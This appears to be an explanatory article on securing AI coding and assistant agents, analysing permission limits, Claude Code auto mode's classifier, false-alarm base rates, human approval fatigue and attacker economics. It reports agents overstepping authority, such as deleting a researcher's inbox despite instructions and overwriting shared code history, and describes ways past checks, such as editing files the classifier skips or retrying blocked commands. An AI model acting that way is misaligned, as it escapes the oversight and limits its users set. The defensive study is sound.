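| List of needed tool names | 35.5% | 100% | – | – |
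| List of exact calls from the answer key | 0.2% | 91% | – | – |

Progent and AC4A leaked almost the same amount, but the agent completed far more tasks with Progent. A defence can therefore prevent the agent from completing many tasks without leaving less authority open. The leakage scores of the top four defences are too close to rank. When Sharma and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model behind the defences, all four allowed fewer of the calls that the tasks needed.

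Auto mode leaked nearly as much as a bare list of tool names, and it would have allowed the calls behind 74 of the 581 attacks it was scored on. Yet in the Trajectory Labs tests, no attack got through auto mode on recent Claude models. These results are compatible because auto mode aims to block destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions, and lets many unneeded calls through by design. Ajar also measures what would happen if the model proposed the attacker's call, which a model that ignores planted instructions never does.

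The test may also be somewhat unfair to auto mode. The researchers got its verdicts by using the system prompt to tell Claude Code to make each call. They concluded that the verdicts were about the call, not the prompt, but when they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

Ajar doesn't show that open authority leads to successful attacks, because the AgentDojo attack the researchers considered no longer works even on their undefended agent. Also, about 73% of the labels for whether a call is needed rest on the researchers' own rules, without confirmation from the benchmark.

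### Permissions that last for one task

Progent updates its policy during a task, for example by narrowing a tool to the record that the agent has just read. When Sharma and colleagues switched off the updates, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of needed calls allowed hardly changed. Narrowing permissions during a task can therefore reduce leakage with little effect on the calls the agent needs. However, Progent sometimes refused legitimate calls that it allowed at another point in the same task, which happened with 16 calls.

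OpenAI's guide applies a similar idea to credentials:

1. A request creates a task, with a token that records who asked and what the task may do.
2. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular system and action.
3. That system checks whether the task covers the action.
4. The credentials expire when the task ends.

If something goes wrong, the security team has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials separately, because other services may still accept its tokens after the task has stopped, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

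Expiry protects better against stolen credentials than against a hijacked agent. Suppose an assistant sorts the mail for 20 minutes every night. A credential that works only during the run is valid for 1.4% of the day, so a thief has little chance to use it later. But a malicious email hijacks the assistant during the run, while the credential is valid, so only the credential's scope limits what the attacker can do.

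The nightly job also needs a new credential for every run. If the user has to grant it each time, the job can no longer run unattended. A separate service can issue it automatically, but then the service holds the standing access instead of the agent. That is still safer, because the service doesn't read strangers' email, but anyone who can alter the scheduled task can obtain fresh credentials from the service.

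OpenAI's guide advises pausing for approval when a legitimate task turns out to need more access. Approval may take a minute during the day, but waiting for it can delay a nightly job until morning. The guide also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can drive people to less governed tools. It suggests starting with a narrowly defined purpose and expanding the agent's access as evidence grows that the limits work.

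## What does a false alarm cost?

A classifier that checks an agent's actions restricts the agent less than a permission limit does, because the agent keeps all its access and loses only the calls that the classifier blocks. The classifier disrupts legitimate work only when it raises a false alarm. But dangerous actions are rare, and if they are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier raises more false alarms than correct ones.

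### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the proportion of dangerous cases among all those a defence examines. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed how a low base rate undermines systems that monitor computers for signs of a break-in. The article starts with a medical test that is right about 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are sick but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

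The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *b* be the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the false negative rate. Out of *N* cases, *N* × *b* are dangerous, and the defence flags a share 1 − *m* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are harmless, and it flags a share *f* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms makes *N* cancel out:

share of alarms that are true = *b* × (1 − *m*) ÷ [*b* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

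When *b* is tiny, the share of alarms that are false depends mostly on *f*. Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms would be false. If it flagged only 70% of the break-in records, 42% of its alarms would be false. If it flagged all of them but also one in 1,000 harmless records, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

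Now suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A check with a false positive rate of 0.4% and a false negative rate of 17% produces

- 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 false alarms
- 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8 true alarms

so only about one alarm in six is true. With a false positive rate of 8.5%, there would be about 850 false alarms. The base rate of 10 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the more accurate check would raise 83 true alarms and still only about 40 false ones. The two kinds of alarm are equally common when about one action in 200 is dangerous.

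Researchers often test detectors on sets in which half the cases are attacks, which hides how often alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Chen and colleagues tested their guard for browser agents on 500 web pages with injections and 500 without. The smaller version of the guard flagged 484 of the injected pages and 2 of the clean ones, so 99.6% of its alarms were true. If only one page in 1,000 contained an injection, about four in five alarms would be false at the same error rates.

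Small tests also leave the false positive rate uncertain. *Parallax* (2026) describes a defence that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate of almost 6%, or nearly 600 false alarms in 10,000 legitimate actions. A tester would need about 750 legitimate actions without a false alarm to rule out a rate above 0.4% with 95% confidence.

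At its strictest setting, the same defence blocked 18 of the 50 actions. A classifier trained to recognise injected text caused 14 of these false alarms, flagging ordinary file changes, emails and web requests with complete confidence. The default configuration avoids this by sending such actions to a language model that considers the context.

### How false alarms add up

A rate that looks negligible for one action can be high for a whole session. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless actions is

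1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 checked actions has a 1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. The chance is 18% for 50 actions and 98% for 1,000. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, a session of 200 actions would have 17 false alarms on average.

Real errors are probably not independent. If a classifier doesn't recognise a company's own server, it may block every attempt to use that server. At a rate of 0.4%, the average is still 0.8 false alarms per 200 actions, but they occur in fewer sessions, with several in each.

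Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code auto mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block, whether justified or not. If the false positive rate were 0.4% and errors were independent, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of only 26 checked actions. Either most of Gusto's sessions contain few checked actions, the errors cluster, or the false positive rate there is lower than 0.4%.

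### What auto mode's classifier receives

Auto mode is a useful case to study because Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and because many people now use it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan as of November.

Many actions never reach the classifier. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the harness automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because users can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Not checking the routine actions saves time and prevents false alarms on them.

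For each action it checks, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far. The harness removes everything else the agent has written, because an agent that is about to do something harmful might also write a persuasive justification for it.

The harness also removes tool results, because an attacker's text would arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, so the file can't mislead it. The classifier can still block the action, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

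The classifier can't check what the agent has learned from its tools. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user didn't name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier blocks a command that force-deletes a folder if the folder's location came only from the output of an earlier command. The classifier can't determine which folder the command would delete, so the block is a false alarm if the user wants that folder deleted. The agent can get past the block by writing out the full location.

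Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to judge. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the classifier a little more context, such as whether a code repository is public.

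### Trading false alarms for misses

In auto mode's two-stage check, the fast filter is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the reasoning stage checks the same input again. The harness blocks the action only if both stages flag it, so the reasoning stage can cancel the filter's alarms but can't add new ones. This reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Anthropic measured this on three sets of actions:

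| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also more than doubled the misses on overeager actions and tripled them on attempted leaks.

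In the example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, the reasoning stage prevents about 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. That is a good trade if a missed dangerous action does less harm than roughly 780 false alarms. If each false alarm wastes 30 seconds, 780 of them waste six and a half hours. Losing a copy of some old code might be less harmful than losing that much time, but losing a company's live database would be far worse.

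This calculation assumes that people keep using the check, but a developer who gets 17 false alarms in a session may well switch it off.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then overwrites the history of those changes on the shared server, which the request didn't mention. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. This is unsurprising, since users often do expect an agent to infer steps they haven't spelled out.

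The 17% figure is much less certain than the 0.4%. It comes from about 9 misses in only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. This uncertainty hardly affects the share of alarms that are true, which stays between 15% and 19% in the example above. But the share of dangerous actions that get through could be anywhere from about half to nearly double what Anthropic measured.

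The way Anthropic collected the 52 cases adds to the uncertainty. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these cases, and it may do worse on new ones.

### A harder test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on tasks where it is hard to tell how much the user has authorised. They wrote 128 requests for DevOps work (running and maintaining software systems) in which the agent had to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart faulty services or clear out stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they might cover, and whether a mistake would affect a live system.

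For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch. "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", for example, covers the user's own job for that ticket but not a colleague's. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

| How auto mode handled the action | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
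|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked it | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Harness allowed it as a file edit | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, a false negative rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones, a false positive rate of 19.8%. Among the actions the classifier checked, the false negative rate was 70.3% and the false positive rate was 31.9%.

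These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but they come from very different cases. Anthropic measured false alarms on its employees' everyday work, most of which is easy to recognise as harmless. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of the agent's actions went beyond what was permitted. They stress that their results neither contradict Anthropic's nor predict how auto mode performs in normal use.

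In the simulated systems, the lists of jobs, services and stored files were themselves files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for a task, it often edited the list directly, which auto mode allows without a check. Clearing out stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and the agent made 49 of those 78 changes by editing a file. This gap matters less in ordinary programming, where a bad edit usually does no harm until someone runs the code. But some companies control their servers through files like these, and for them it could be serious.

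File edits explain only some of the misses. Anthropic's post includes examples where auto mode should stop an agent that goes too far on a vague request, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job. In this test, it let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs. To do better, the classifier would need to know who owns each branch or job, but the harness withholds the tool results containing that information to protect the classifier from injected text. This protection makes the classifier worse at catching some of the agent's own mistakes.

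The classifier was stricter when a request involved live systems. The false negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Many of the false alarms occurred during service restarts, when the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and was blocked again. Such clustering makes the independence assumption unrealistic.

Alarms in this test were more likely to be true than they would be in everyday work, even though the classifier made many more errors. Unauthorised actions were so common that 27 of the 49 alarms were true. If only 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, auto mode would raise about 2 true alarms and almost 2,000 false ones.

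Auto mode hardly changed how many of the 128 tasks the agent completed safely. It completed 42 with auto mode and 38 without any check. Ji and colleagues ran each request only once, so a difference of four could easily be chance. They used Claude Opus to label the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed auto mode's rules many times since April, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

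### What happens after an alarm

The same false alarm can waste a few seconds or a whole night's work, depending on how the harness responds. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that, in conventional systems, acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores its alarms. The article therefore analyses rules for responding to alarms, instead of just ways to make detectors more accurate.

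Ending the session is the most disruptive response to a false alarm. If every false alarm ended the session, a false positive rate of 0.4% would cut short 55% of sessions with 200 checked actions, assuming independent errors. Stopping makes more sense when the agent has done little work so far or when the next mistake could be irreversible.

Asking a person whether to continue preserves the agent's work but interrupts someone. Chen and colleagues' guard asks the user when it flags a web page, and ends the task only if the user refuses to continue. With 0.8 false alarms per session and a five-minute wait for each answer, the average delay is four minutes per session, but a question asked at night can hold up the agent until morning.

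People also respond less carefully when most alarms are false. Axelsson drew on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, five in six alarms are false. In Anthropic's own comparison, people approving commands by hand missed far more dangerous ones than auto mode did.

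When auto mode blocks an action, it normally lets the agent try again. The harness returns the block as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. A false alarm then leads to one retry. If each retry takes 30 seconds, false alarms add an average of 24 seconds to a session of 200 checked actions.

Wu and colleagues describe two cases in which explaining why a command was blocked helped the agent finish its task. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which would also have overwritten some of the source code. In the other, a requested database update would also have deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands because they were exactly what the user had asked for. Caper had observed their effects in a sandbox, so it blocked them and explained why. In the first case, the agent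 then copied the files itself. In the second, it backed up the database and ran only the update.

But retries also give a hijacked or overeager agent more chances to do harm. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Repeating the same command probably helps much less, because the classifier receives almost the same input each time. Trying a different route to the same harmful result is a bigger risk.

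Auto mode limits this by pausing after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and asking the user about the next action. Runs with no user present originally ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness now blocks the action and lets the agent continue. That protects the rest of the work, but no number of blocks will end the run if an agent keeps trying to do something harmful.

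When a filter flags a request, a weaker model can sometimes answer it. Anthropic does this with the misuse filters on Claude Fable 5, which are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help with biology or cybersecurity. A less capable Claude model answers the flagged requests. The launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called this a much better experience than a refusal and reported that over 95% of sessions never needed it.

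Anthropic could tolerate many false alarms because a user whose question is wrongly flagged still gets an answer from a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false alarms, but it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, biology requests going to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

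*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives an idea of what users lose. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filters rerouted responses to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the filters affected about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have passed the same share of those tasks as of the others, switching models lowered the overall pass rate by 0.8 percentage points, and refusing the tasks outright would have lowered it by about 3.5. This is a rough estimate, because the affected tasks may have been easier or harder than the others.

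Anthropic has continued to loosen these filters. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's early testing, Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

A filter can block fewer requests without becoming more accurate if the company changes what it allows. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives for that earlier model, but attributes part of it to a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities, which had previously counted as dangerous.

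Switching to a weaker model is much less useful against prompt injection. A model that knows less biology is safer for answering questions about viruses, but it isn't necessarily harder to hijack. In Anthropic's browser tests, Opus 4.8 without safeguards was much easier to hijack than the newer Opus 5. If a filter flags a web page as a possible attack, passing the page to the older model could make a hijack more likely.

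## When does human approval stop working?

A harness can hold an action until a person approves it. The argument for doing so is that users know better than any classifier what they meant by "clean up the PR", and they may also know whether the department head really approved a refund.

Human approval works only if the person gets few enough requests to pay attention to each, can understand their content, has time to check it, and has a real option to refuse.

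Shell commands often fail the second condition because their text doesn't reveal their effects. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine setup, but the program it fetches steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person reading the same command has little more information to judge it by.

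Approvers also need to understand more than the command they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done, usually while using the agent for their own work. They say current interfaces are not designed to support this.

Human approval stops working when a refusal doesn't stop the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. The instruction was only text for the model, and no rule in the harness enforced it. Users also need a way to finish the task after refusing, since someone who must either approve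 or abandon the task will usually approve.

### What attention costs

Suppose an agent makes 100 approval requests a day. A reviewer who spends 5 seconds on each needs about 8 minutes a day, while one who spends 60 seconds needs 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Neither figure includes the time it takes to return to interrupted work.

In five seconds, a user can recognise a familiar command but can hardly work out what an unfamiliar one does. Users who want the agent to save time will therefore be tempted to skim. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that using an agent is pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

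Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how much time careful checking takes. They had 36 people complete small programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes wrote code with a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

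The participants rarely realised they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study covered reviewing code rather than approving commands, but it suggests that people can't be relied on to notice when they have checked too little.

### The planted command

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as approval requests accumulate. Anthropic published the largest test of it in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

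The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding human approval prompts to the classifier would have raised the share blocked in this test only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, which more breaks would not have fixed.

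People would probably do better on their own work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in it could do real damage. Because the project wasn't theirs, they also had less of the knowledge that makes approval valuable. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better in the study. The sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the result, but the 13.6% figure isn't a reliable estimate for an engineer looking after a live database. Willison finds it entirely believable that auto mode beats constant approval, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

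People did much better under easier conditions in Yan's experiment, which had no company sponsor. It simulated a day with a personal assistant for 113 people from outside the software industry. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language; 11 were needed for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the unneeded ones and approved 94.1% of the needed ones. They took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action.

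Yan's participants had few requests to review, readable descriptions and no other work to do, but still approved about 40% of the actions that went too far. Some of those approvals may not be mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The participants also had no real money or data at stake.

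### What people do with real prompts

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though it gave the figure as 93% in an earlier post. A careful reviewer would also have a high approval rate if nearly all requests were safe, so these figures don't prove carelessness. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9% of them. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer is known for each one.

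Many users choose settings that skip approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule by hand that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are narrow, but by Anthropic's count 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. 62% of users had either turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

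Users who switch off approval prompts no longer get them for the rare commands they would have wanted to stop.

Independent surveys show that many people don't read permission prompts closely. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people probably read less carefully than they say.

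Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Telling people about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them check requests closely.

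Records of actual behaviour support this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% as reviewers gained experience, while the typical submission stayed the same size and reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but the researchers think habit under a growing workload fits the whole pattern better.

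### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve.

An agent presents a plan once, before it has done much, so changing course wastes little work. The plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants done, which is what they know best. Rejecting it is also an easy way to ask for a better one. A permission prompt, by contrast, appears in the middle of the work and concerns a detail the user may never have thought about.

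The contrast suggests that agents should ask users to approve the overall approach instead of each command. But most rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user might just want a different design, so the contrast doesn't show that people would spot a dangerous step in a plan. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Approving a plan is more useful if the harness then checks that the agent follows it.

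Developers' own preferences fit this fairly well. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who inspect the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, perhaps because the changes give them something concrete to judge.

### Why clicking through can be reasonable

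Users may not be to blame for this. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks would. Like any other control, advice is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the effort it requires.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and takes up 10 hours of each victim's time. The average loss is 0.1 hours per user per year, or about one second a day, so advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack. Herley's most striking example was browser warnings about websites' security certificates. As far as Herley could determine, essentially all of them were false alarms, and there was no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

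At 5 seconds each, 100 approval requests a day take about 35 hours over 250 working days. If someone clicking at that speed catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, reviewing is worthwhile only if those commands would otherwise do more than about 255 hours' worth of damage a year. Reading each request for a minute takes about 417 hours a year, so even a reviewer who catches every dangerous command would need to prevent more than 417 hours' worth of damage. For a developer whose work is backed up and far from any live system, turning off the prompts may well be rational.

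Approving commands without checking them may be much less rational for the company than for the developer. Herley noted that banks usually covered their customers' fraud losses, which gave customers even less reason to make an effort. Similarly, a developer who approves a bad command without checking it saves time, while the employer or its customers may bear most of the loss. Herley also thought users were right to care about average harm and discount the worst case. That is reasonable for small, frequent losses, but not when a company could lose its only copy of something important.

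### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

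These are percentages of flagged sessions, so calculating the rate of harm in ordinary use also requires the share of sessions that were flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 10,000, reversing the ranking. These flagging rates are invented, but the ranking could also reverse in practice if, for example, the systems often flagged attempts that auto mode had already blocked.

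Users also chose their own mode, and those working on live systems may prefer manual approval. Their mistakes would do more damage regardless of the approval prompts. Because many users have broad allow rules, some of the harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt. The comparison is a reason to doubt that manual mode, as people actually use it, is safer than auto mode, but it provides little evidence about how well careful approval works.

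### Asking less often

If attention is limited, asking about everything could let more danger through than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this in a simulation. A guard scores each of 125 coding actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer, whose reliability after *n* reviews is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first *C* reviews, then reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With *C* = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best available result came from sending 64% of all actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

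An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

Turan says that the result follows from the assumed curve, which doesn't come from measurements of people. Anthropic's testers fit the curve only loosely, since they got worse over time but started far from perfect. In Yan's results, people who got fewer requests didn't block a larger share of unneeded actions. A second group was asked about only 10 of the 18 actions, after a model had allowed the rest, and it blocked 53.9% of the unneeded ones, no better than the group that decided on all 18. Cutting the number of requests probably matters more when there are hundreds.

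Users could also set rules in advance. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent was at work. They then approved two thirds of the unneeded actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the unneeded actions. Some participants also approved actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, accepting 24 of 56 such requests.

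*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems along with commercial agents. It found that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control those guardrails.

### Where approval still helps

The case for approval is strongest for rare actions that are irreversible or valuable. A person who can skim 100 requests in 8 minutes could instead spend a full minute on each of eight. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of being a serious mistake, a minute's careful reading is worthwhile when the mistake would waste more than about 17 hours of work and the reader would catch it. Deleting a live database or making a large payment easily meets that threshold, but editing a file under version control doesn't. For actions like that, Yan suggests a short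 countdown in which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards.

Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that people manually review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. Its earlier post said someone who carefully approves every action by hand would arguably be worse off with the classifier. This is consistent with the tester study, which measured people who mostly weren't being careful.

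The Frontier Model Forum supports confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions because it gives users a chance to catch errors caused by misunderstandings or attacks. But it worries that prompts people ignore or click through create an "illusion of oversight". It adds that checking each output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel and influence one another.

The illusion is itself dangerous, because a company that believes a person is checking may give the agent more access. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor test of whether approval works. A company could learn more from Anthropic's method of occasionally swapping in a harmless imitation of a dangerous request to see how many people refuse it.

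Reviewers who get fewer requests may also lose the skill to judge them. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in. Someone who approves one database change a month may read the request carefully but no longer know enough about the database to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that keeps their skills up, but their position paper doesn't test whether these measures improve approval decisions. The measures would also add to the cost of human approval, which looks cheap because it mainly takes up the user's time.

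## What does an attack cost the attacker?

Attackers weigh effort against reward, much as users do when they click through approval requests because careful reading takes more time than it seems to save. A defence that sometimes fails can still deter people who attack agents for money if it makes the attacks unprofitable.

### When an attack pays

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* the attacker's gain from a success, and *c* the cost of an attempt. On average, the attack pays when

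*p* × *G* > *c*

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, express the same condition in terms of the defence. If the defence stops a share *s* of attempts, attacking stops being profitable once

*s* > 1 − *c* ÷ *G*

Suppose hijacking an email assistant is worth $500 to an attacker. If each attempt takes $100 worth of someone's time, a defence has to stop just over 80% of attempts to make the attack unprofitable. If an attempt costs 10 cents, the defence has to stop more than 99.98%. The same filter could therefore deter a criminal who writes each email by hand but not one who automates the work.

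The condition assumes that attackers care about average profit. A spy or a vandal may attack at a loss, and a criminal may pass up a profitable attack because ordinary phishing earns more for the same effort.

### One text and many readers

Some of an attacker's costs arise once and others arise for every victim. Let *F* be the one-off cost of preparing an attack, *c* the cost for each further victim, and *N* the number of agents that read the planted text. Then

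profit = *N* × (*p* × *G* − *c*) − *F*

Herley distinguished scalable attacks from targeted ones. The total cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on the number of victims, so *c* is close to zero. A targeted attack requires separate effort for each victim.

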